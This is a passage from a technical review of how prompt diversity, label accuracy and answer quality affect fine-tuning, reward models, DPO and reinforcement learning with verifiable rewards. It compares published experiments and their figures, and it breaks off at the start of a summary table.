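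| Correlation with performance | Yang and colleagues, LLaMA | Yang and colleagues, Qwen | Jung and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | −0.27 | −0.30 | – |
| Entropy of two-word runs | – | – | 0.74 |
| Pairwise embedding distance | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 | – |
| Entropy over reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | – | – | 0.81 |
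| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | – |
| G-Vendi | – | – | 0.90 |

NovelSum, Yang and colleagues' own measure, adds up the distances between samples, giving more weight to near neighbours. It also enlarges distances in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where texts that look alike may differ in substance. The researchers designed it after studying where other measures failed on the LLaMA datasets, so the 0.97 correlation probably overstates how well it works. It is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the exponent on the crowding factor lowered the correlation to 0.76.

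Both studies measured fine-tuning data that included answers. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of varied prompts from that of varied answers. They had one model rewrite all the answers to keep quality similar, then varied the diversity of either the prompts or the answers in datasets of 10,000 samples. According to their fitted lines, going from the least to the most diverse prompts raised chat scores by 2.4 points when they measured diversity by topics and by 4.9 when they used tags, but lowered scores by 5.5 when they used distinct tokens. More varied tokens in the answers, which the model learned to imitate, raised scores by 5.4.

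Su and colleagues argue that a correlation with performance does not prove that a measure captures diversity, since the measure may reflect something else that helps training. They built sets of Wikipedia sentences that differed in one component of diversity at a time and checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly, without training any models. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and computes an entropy from it, did best. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Some results changed with the embedding model, so a ranking of measures from one setup may not hold in another.

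Reinforcement learning experiments have varied the diversity of prompt pools but have not compared ways of measuring it against each other. *Forge* (2026) measured diversity by the number of task types. Training on ten types gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tasks, against 53.0 for three types with 3.3 times as much data per type. The paper concludes that task diversity matters more than quantity, though 0.6 points is a small margin. *CircuitLens* (2026) found that its method for selecting problems beat random selection by up to 2.9% on a diverse mathematics pool but had no detectable effect on a narrow one.

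Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, come closest to testing a formula for diversity. They selected a fifth of a mathematics pool in two steps. The first favoured subsets whose similarity matrix had a large determinant, with extra weight for representative problems, and the second favoured problems of medium difficulty for the policy. Leaving out the first step lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points on three benchmarks, while leaving out the second lowered them by 0.8 to 3.1. The first step therefore mattered less than selecting for difficulty in this pool, but the effect of diversity alone is unknown because that step also selects for representativeness.

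## How does prompt diversity shape what a reward model learns?

A reward model learns from labelled responses to a limited set of prompts, then scores responses to new prompts. Whether varied training prompts help it do this depends on what the model can learn from each label and on how much the labels repeat the same information.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models learn from preference pairs by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

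−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the same function as in the DPO formula, turns a score gap g into a probability. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores two stories about the bear at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a contractor prefers the first story. The loss is 0.37 if the contractor does prefer it and 1.17 if not. The training update to the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the outcome that didn't occur, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A label the model rated unlikely therefore changes it more than one it rated likely.

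The loss also shows why preference pairs leave the overall level of a prompt's scores undetermined. A constant c(x) added to the score of every response to prompt x cancels:

(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, adding 5 to the score of every bear story and subtracting 3 from the score of every tax summary would leave the loss unchanged. A reward model therefore learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt how those responses rank and how far apart they are, but not whether a given story is better than a given summary. Training the policy doesn't require that comparison, but it does require the reward model to rank responses correctly on prompts that weren't in its training pairs.

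Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain why reward modelling is harder than the problem the Bradley-Terry method originally solved. They contrast it with public chatbot contests, in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. That is enough data to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores would take on the order of N log N.

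A reward model needs less data because it computes scores from an embedding of the prompt and response. A label on one bear story also shifts the scores of similar stories, and perhaps those of stories about foxes, but probably has little effect on the scores of bug reports. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, though the guarantee improves more slowly when the embedding has more dimensions. The guarantee applies only to comparisons like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover kinds of prompts that the data lacks.

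### Comparisons across prompts

A judge could also compare responses to different prompts, for example by deciding whether a story fulfills its request better than a summary fulfills a different request. The difference between the two scores then includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), where the prompts' constants no longer cancel as they do when both responses answer the same prompt. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined, instead of one per prompt.

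This extra information does not help the policy, so the argument for such comparisons depends on the accuracy of the labels. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge errs more often when two responses are close in quality, as responses sampled from the same model for the same prompt often are. In one of their examples, rewards follow a normal distribution and judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread of the rewards raises this to 77.8%.

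Comparing responses across prompts widens the spread of reward gaps because average response quality differs between prompts. If rewards have variance s² within a prompt and the prompt averages have variance v, the variance of the gap between two responses rises from 2s² to 2s² + 2v. If v = 3s², the typical gap doubles, which in this example gives the same improvement in label accuracy.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons in place of humans. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the existing model scored its choice. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts chose better responses, even though this test only involves ranking responses to the same prompt.

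The gain was largest when the researchers deliberately made the ordinary pairs uninformative by scoring ten responses to each prompt and keeping the two ranked in the middle. The gain was small when they paired the best response with the worst instead. Randomly sampled pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that uninformative pairs are common in practice.

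This result comes from a simulated judge and may not hold for people. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can compare a story with a tax summary as easily as it compares two stories. People may find the first comparison much harder, which could make their labels less accurate rather than more.

### Why comparisons on one prompt overlap

The six to 36 pairs from each InstructGPT ranking carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. There are 362,880 possible orders of nine responses, so identifying one takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, roughly half as many as the 36 comparisons.

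When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the overlapping pairs into one dataset, as if they were independent, the reward model overfit within a single pass. A response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could use it for eight separate updates. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then processed each response only once, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons improved considerably.

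All the comparisons on a prompt also share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. If the request for a bear story happens to be one where people like a moral at the end, all 36 labels may favour morals, and no number of further comparisons on the same request will show that most requests are different. A simpler version of the formula for gradient noise describes the effect. For P prompts with k comparisons each, the expected squared error of an average estimated from the labels is

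(between-prompt variance)/P + (within-prompt variance)/(P × k).

The within-prompt variance measures how much individual comparisons scatter around the true value for their prompt. The table uses variances of 1 and 4, chosen for illustration, and a fixed total of 40,000 comparisons.

| Prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
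| 1,000 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.000125 |

The total number of comparisons is fixed, so the within-prompt part stays the same and only the number of prompts matters. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule while comparing language models by the probabilities they assign to responses. For a fixed number of responses, the error in this comparison is lowest with one response per prompt, if more independent prompts are available at no extra cost.

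This is a simplified sampling model. A reward model learns a scoring function rather than an average, and the formula assumes that comparisons on the same prompt are independent given that prompt, which is not true of pairs from a shared ranking. The size of the benefit also depends on the variances. If the between-prompt variance were 0.01 instead of 1, going from 10,000 prompts to 40,000 would reduce the error by less than 1%.

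### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

Hou and colleagues tested the choice directly on a reward model for mathematics. In one series of runs, they used all 11,000 questions in a dataset and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, from an eighth of the set upward. The two series overlap in size, so that, for example, 11,000 questions with five solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 labelled solutions.

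They then had a language model write 4 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, and measured how often the solution the reward model scored highest was correct. For the same amount of training data, adding questions consistently improved accuracy more than adding solutions per question, and the difference was larger with 64 test solutions than with 4. With 40 training solutions per question, accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

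The labels in this experiment recorded whether each solution was correct, not which of two solutions a person preferred. Hou and colleagues trained on them with a classification loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The classification loss depends on c(x), since adding a constant to every score for a question changes the predicted probability that each solution is correct. A reward model can also learn from a single labeled solution without comparing it to another. Because of these differences, the results may not carry over exactly to preference pairs.

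An experiment in text retrieval had a similar result. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models with a fixed total number of labels that marked passages as relevant to a query. It compared one label for every query with two labels for half of the queries, three for a third and four for a quarter. Ranking quality at the top of the results fell as the labels covered fewer queries.

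Song and colleagues found the opposite in a study of preference data. They divided 48,000 labelled responses among 24,000, 16,000 or 12,000 prompts. The table gives the average scores that a separate reward model assigned to the trained policies' responses. Policies in the "ranking" columns learned from the full order of the responses, while those in the "fine-tuning" columns learned to imitate only the top-ranked response.

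| Prompts × responses | Pairs | OPT-1.3B, ranking | OPT-1.3B, fine-tuning | LLaMA-7B, ranking | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 24,000 | 53.78 | 52.63 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 48,000 | 54.67 | 54.18 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 72,000 | 55.30 | 55.06 | 57.50 | 56.13 |

More prompts helped when the number of responses per prompt stayed the same. For OPT-1.3B with the ranking method, increasing the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000 with two responses each raised the score by 1.00, while keeping 12,000 prompts and doubling the responses to four raised it by 2.52. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses from the LLaMA-7B policies, and report that the comparison confirmed the advantage of more responses.

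The most important difference between the two studies is probably that Hou and colleagues trained a reward model, while Song and colleagues trained policies directly on the responses. A policy that imitates the best response in each ranking benefits from a longer ranking because the best of four responses tends to be better than the best of two. If response quality followed a normal distribution, the best of two would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four would average 1.03.

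The fine-tuning results support this explanation. Fine-tuning ignores the order of the lower-ranked responses, yet the score for OPT-1.3B rose by 2.43 points with half as many prompts, more than the 1.52 points gained by the ranking method. Song and colleagues note that a longer ranking is more likely to contain a good response. For LLaMA-7B, the ranking method gained more than fine-tuning, so the order of the responses probably also contributed.

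Their budget also counts responses rather than comparisons. Four responses yield six pairs, so the dataset with the fewest prompts (12,000, with four responses each) had three times as many pairs as the one with the most (24,000, with two responses each). Some of the six comparisons can be inferred from the others, so the difference in information is smaller. Identifying a ranking of four responses takes about 4.6 yes-or-no answers, which is about 55,000 answers for the 12,000 prompts, compared with 24,000 for the single pairs. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, every solution had one label, so datasets of equal size had equal numbers of labels.

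The source of the extra responses may also have mattered. The original dataset had two responses per prompt, and Song and colleagues added two more from other models, Curie and Alpaca, so the longer rankings also included new kinds of responses. The reward model that ranked all four came from the same open-source project as the one used for the final scores, and the two may share biases that favour certain responses.

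Finally, the studies cover different ranges of responses per prompt. Song and colleagues went from two to four, whereas Hou and colleagues went from five to 40. Both results could hold if a third or fourth response adds a lot and a thirtieth adds very little.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give another reason not to apply results from direct policy training to reward models. They trained two versions of each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference data. One version computed the reward with a separate output, as InstructGPT's reward model did. The other derived it from the probability that the model assigned to the response, as in DPO.

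The versions with a separate output more often had the higher accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses. The others relied more on the exact tokens in their training data, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from that data. Song and colleagues' ranking method also scores a response by its probability under the policy, so it may need training on more wordings of a good answer than a reward model does. No experiment has tested whether this explains their result.

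Both allocation experiments varied the number of distinct prompts taken from the same source and tested on similar prompts. Neither varied the range of topics or tasks, so a pool that covers more kinds of request could help more or less than their results suggest.

### Large collections and chosen pairs

By 2025, public preference data had become plentiful but repetitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a widely used test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other tests did not reliably improve.

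Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after checking the labels, and trained eight reward models. The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. They credit careful curation as well as scale. Their models differ from earlier ones in the number of pairs, the range of sources and the quality of the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied prompts.

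Part of their method collected more data for the kinds of prompt that the reward model handled badly. They tested the model on pairs with human-verified labels and, for each one, retrieved new pairs with similar conversations and task descriptions. If the model ranked a pair wrongly, they retrieved eight. If it ranked the pair correctly with predicted probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9. They repeated this over eight rounds.

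Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, derive a rule for choosing pairs from the Bradley–Terry model. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a reward that is linear in the embedding Φ of a prompt and response, the information from a set of pairs is the matrix

Σ (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Their preferred rule chooses the set with the largest determinant.

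Suppose the embedding has only two features, a story's length and whether it has a moral, and p = 0.5 for every pair. Ten pairs that differ only in length, by one unit each, give a determinant of 0 because they provide no information about how much people value a moral. Five pairs that differ only in length and five that differ only in whether the story has a moral give 1.56. The formula contains only differences between responses, so in this linear model varied prompts help only to the extent that they produce responses that differ in new ways. A thousand topics would still give a determinant of 0 if the responses to each one differed only in length.

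The formula also indicates how close in quality two compared responses should be. If all pairs differ along the same direction and have a reward gap g, the information is proportional to g²p(1 − p). This is zero for identical responses, small when one response is far better, and largest at a gap of about 2.4, where people choose the better response 92% of the time. That fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that randomly sampled responses are often too similar to be informative. The formula comes from classical experimental design, and two selection rules from that field did best and were the most stable in tests of eight rules with three language models. Allowing comparisons across prompts made labeling more efficient still.

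Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend closer comparisons because their goal is different: to rank every pair in a given collection correctly. Their method puts a confidence interval around each pair's reward gap and selects the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. For example, it labels a pair with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.3, where either response could be better, before a pair with a gap of 2 ± 1. The second gap is estimated less precisely, but its whole interval is above zero, so the better response is already clear.

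They prove that this can save many labels. In one constructed case, there are d unrelated pairs, of which one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A standard rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Labeling clear-cut pairs may even do harm. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a policy write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it further on selected pairs. Compared with random pairs, those with the smallest predicted gaps gave better results and those with the largest gave worse ones. Adding the remaining 5,000 pairs to the 15,000 closest lowered performance, although the dataset then covered more prompts. As in the experiment by Song and colleagues, a reward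 model supplied the labels, and the researchers trained the policy directly.

Most of this research takes the prompts as given. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that actively choosing response pairs produced better reward models than choosing them by fixed rules, and that the advantage held across several prompt sources. It leaves the choice of prompts and explicit diversity requirements to future work.

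### Tests with reworded prompts

A reward model can reach a low loss without making much use of the prompt. If most labels favour accurate, well-organized responses, whatever the request, the model can predict the labels largely from the responses. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct this. The training data would need to include pairs of responses whose label reverses when the prompt changes. For example, a playful story would be preferred to a solemn one if the request came from a nursery school, but the solemn one would be preferred if it came from a funeral director.

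*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test of this kind with 1,097 items. Each item has four responses to the same basic request, written in styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organization. Each response has a prompt that makes it the right choice. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so an item contains 12 prompts.

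A model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order, so it would choose the right response from a pair 50% of the time and from all four 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including general language models prompted to act as judges. The table compares the two strongest with a weaker judge that scores each response separately. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

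| Reward model | Right response from a pair | Right response from four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to score each response | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The Skywork model is the largest Qwen3-based model that Liu and colleagues trained on their 26 million pairs. Even with that much data from so many sources, it chose the wrong response from a pair 30% of the time, and rewording the prompt changed its ranking in 42% of cases. Ranking four responses means choosing one of 24 possible orders, so a small change in judgement can alter the result. Consistency should be considered alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Qwen3-235B was about as accurate as the Skywork model but far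 more sensitive to wording.

This inconsistency matters for policy training because the same response can earn a different reward when a user rephrases the request. Zhou and Li did not train policies with the reward models, so their test doesn't show how much damage this does. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, in English. The items vary style while holding correctness fixed, so a reward model with a low score could still be good at recognizing wrong answers.

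## Does prompt diversity matter more than answer quality?

Whether prompt diversity matters more than answer quality depends on what "answer quality" means. It can mean the quality of the answers a model imitates in fine-tuning, the accuracy of preference labels, the quality of the responses those labels compare, or the correctness of reference answers.

Most experiments change answer quality while keeping the prompts the same. These experiments can show that answer quality matters, but whether it matters more than prompt diversity also depends on how much the researchers changed each.

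### Answers that the policy imitates

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 43,500 mathematics prompts with two sets of answers. One set contained long step-by-step reasoning, and the other only the final solutions. They did this with both the ordinary pretrained model and a version they had pretrained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

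They then trained all four models by reinforcement learning under one of three poor conditions at a time: only eight prompts, wrong reference answers for 70% of prompts, or a reward for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own responses. Models that had imitated only final solutions barely improved or got worse, apart from a modest gain for the version with extra pretraining when reference answers were wrong. After imitating the reasoning, the ordinary model gained modestly in two of the three conditions, and the version with extra pretraining gained the most in all three.

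The two sets had the same prompts but differed in how much of the method they showed. Prompt diversity therefore cannot explain the difference in results, and neither can correctness, because the researchers kept only prompts whose reasoning reached the right answer. Models that had imitated the reasoning also more often produced reasoning that supported their final answers, and Rahman and colleagues think this is why they kept learning instead of memorizing. This fits the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which the written solutions also determined how much the policy later learned.

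Li and colleagues found that varying the topics of prompts helps at this stage too. But the answers in their study were all of similar quality, so their result doesn't show that varied prompts can make up for poor answers.

### Labels on preference pairs

The best-known evidence on preference data comes from Ivison and colleagues, who used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table shows the starting model and nine of the 14 trained models.

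| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web comments | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators, by aspect | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | Language model | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
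| UltraFeedback, overall score | Language model | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | Language model | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Users' votes | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Users' votes | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web answers | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |

Training on HelpSteer worked as well as training on HH-RLHF, with a seventeenth of the pairs. Ivison and colleagues credit HelpSteer's labels, which come from separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, but the two datasets also have different prompts and responses. The two versions of UltraFeedback give a cleaner comparison because they have the same prompts and responses and differ only in the score used to choose the preferred response. The version that used the average of separate scores did 0.7 points better.

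Training on varied prompts can still make a model worse, as happened with the 2023 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots and vote. The prompts cover whatever the public chose to ask, yet training on them lowered the average score from 56.8 to 54.7. Safety fell by 24.5 points, while the other five categories rose by 2.3 on average. The model therefore did learn to follow instructions, about as well as it did from UltraFeedback with three times as many pairs. The researchers suggest that visitors tended to prefer more toxic responses, which would mean the labels rewarded what the safety tests penalize.

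These results come from DPO. Scores fell less when the researchers used the same 2023 data to train a reward model and then ran PPO, but safety still dropped to 79.4 and the average to 55.9. The researchers did not measure the diversity of any dataset, so the table can't show how much diversity contributed to the differences.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied labels, prompts and responses separately, again with DPO but on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Their responses came from 17 open models. To isolate the effect of the labels, they had Llama-3.1-70B score the same responses in six ways. The average after training was 43.45 when it scored each response on its own, 41.47 when it compared two at a time, and 40.33 when it compared two with detailed guidelines and explanations. Changing the labelling method therefore changed the average by up to 3.1 points with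 the prompts unchanged.

The *AIR* experiment used detailed guidelines only to compare two responses and did not test separate scores for a single response. Its poor result for these guidelines therefore does not necessarily contradict the advantage of scoring aspects separately.

Good labels are also hard to identify in advance. A specialized reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.0, but the policy trained on Llama's labels did better by 1.4 points. Neither study measured what share of its labels was wrong, so both show the effect of changing the labelling method rather than of a known error rate.

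### Responses in preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into three subsets by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Each subset had 10,000 prompts, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response from that group of models with a random lower-scoring one. Training on responses from strong, medium and weak models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They concluded that correctly choosing which response in a pair was preferred mattered more than the quality of the responses.

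They then trained on prompts from one source at a time. The averages ranged from 56.7 to 58.9, and they took this as evidence that the choice of prompts matters. But the subsets also differed in size, from 811 to 20,939 prompts. Two sources with about 10,000 prompts each differed by only 0.5 points, and two with about 20,000 differed by 1.0. At similar sizes, changing the source of the prompts had about as much effect as changing the strength of the models. A better argument for variety is that five of the six sources came first in at least one category.

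*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) later found a much larger effect of response quality. It used the same Tulu 3 model as *AIR* and ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 when the preferred response improved from the second-worst to the best and the rejected response was always the worst. Changing the rejected response while always preferring the best one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

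Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so the researchers separated the two effects. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

Their theory explains the asymmetry. Suppose that π₊(y | x) and π₋(y | x) are the probabilities with which response y appears as the preferred and the rejected response. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss gives y a probability proportional to

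π₀(y | x) × (π₊(y | x) / π₋(y | x))^(1/β).

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model π₀, the formula reduces to π₊, so the ideal policy reproduces the preferred responses. If all the preferred bear stories are dull, the policy will write dull bear stories too. Developers normally set β well below 1, which exaggerates the differences between preferred and rejected responses, but training still doesn't directly encourage a kind of story that appears in no pair.

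A second result links DPO to fine-tuning when the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. When β is small, the lowering cancels out on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so DPO comes close to imitating the preferred responses. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses scored 35.8. In this setting, the quality of preferred responses matters for much the same reason as the quality of written answers.

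The *AIR* experiments also found that the quality of the preferred response matters. Among pairs with similar score gaps, training on those whose preferred response scored at least 8 out of 9 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on those where it scored 6 or less. But training on good responses from other models can sometimes make a policy worse. When He and colleagues paired high-scoring responses from other models with low-scoring ones from the policy's starting model, the average over three benchmarks was 15.9, compared with 29.4 for a mixture and 16.9 before training. They suggest that the policy learned to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality. Another possible reason is that they used stored responses. As training changes the policy, stored rejections stop matching what it would write, so the lowering no longer cancels out.

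Several differences may explain why Ivison and colleagues saw so little effect. They grouped responses by the average strength of the model and then used the best response in each group as the preferred one, so their subsets differed less in quality than the best and worst responses to a single prompt do. They also averaged scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, which preference training changes less than chat scores. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred response raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points but mathematics scores by only 1.1.

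*AIR* also reports the gain from each component as the researchers improved them one after another, with 14,000 pairs throughout. Better labels added 1.78 points, better response pairs 2.46 and better prompts 1.07. This ranking is weak evidence about diversity, because "better prompts" meant prompts on which different models' responses received similar scores, not prompts on a wider range of topics. The researchers also improved the prompts last, when there may have been less left to gain.

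### Reference answers and random rewards

A wrong reference answer can reward incorrect responses as well as withhold reward from correct ones. Suppose the policy gives 16 responses to a mathematics problem, of which four are correct and six make the same mistake. If the reference answer contains that mistake, the six score 1 and the group average is 0.375. GRPO then makes the six more probable and the four correct responses less probable. If the reference is instead a random number that no response matches, all 16 score 0 and the problem does not contribute to the update.

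Some 2025 experiments nevertheless suggested that the correctness of answers hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to the correct answers. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers.

This is surprising because random rewards carry no information about correctness. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong responses and rejects a share b of correct ones, the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong responses is

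J = 1 − a − b.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss, so a policy rewarded by coin toss should learn nothing on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain under random rewards to GRPO's limit on each update. The limit cuts off some random updates more than others, and on balance this favours behaviour that was already probable after pretraining.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had apparently seen the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem word for word. Much of the Qwen model's gain also came from adapting to an unfamiliar prompt format that had lowered its initial score. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct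 rewards gave steady improvement.

Memorization may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can also help when the model has not seen the test. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2, learned different amounts from identical responses with identical random rewards, so the effect depends partly on the model being trained. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains from incorrect rewards for Qwen3-8B, but no notable gains for Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

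In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the supposedly incorrect reference answers from Shao and colleagues' early experiments and removed 16.4% of the data because the answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognized an equivalent form. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. This was no better than rewarding any response that put its answer in a box. Training on random numbers as reference answers made the model less accurate than it was before training.

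They found a similar effect with natural errors. They had to correct 372 of 600 tasks randomly sampled from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones. Both versions cover the same 600 tasks, so greater variety cannot explain the difference.

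The effect of wrong reference answers depends on the model and the subject. Rahman and colleagues replaced reference answers with the policy's most common wrong answer. Most models stayed close to their normal results when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, but Llama models on those subjects and a Qwen model on graph problems deteriorated at 50% and above. Zhu and Kang found that losses grow steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong answers to 9.8 at 100%. The two findings are compatible because a policy can improve on its starting point and still end up below what it would have achieved with correct answers.

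In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute the remaining disagreement to the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong references taken from the policy's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes. However, the measured losses differ less than the opposing conclusions suggest. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with half the references wrong. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, the literature probably overstates how well reinforcement learning tolerates errors.

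### A verdict for each meaning

None of these studies varied both prompt diversity and answer quality over comparable ranges. The comparison of UltraFeedback subsets came closest, and in it the two had similar effects. Hou and colleagues and Song and colleagues compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt, so their experiments tested the number of answers rather than their quality.

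| Meaning of answer quality | Does prompt diversity matter more? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
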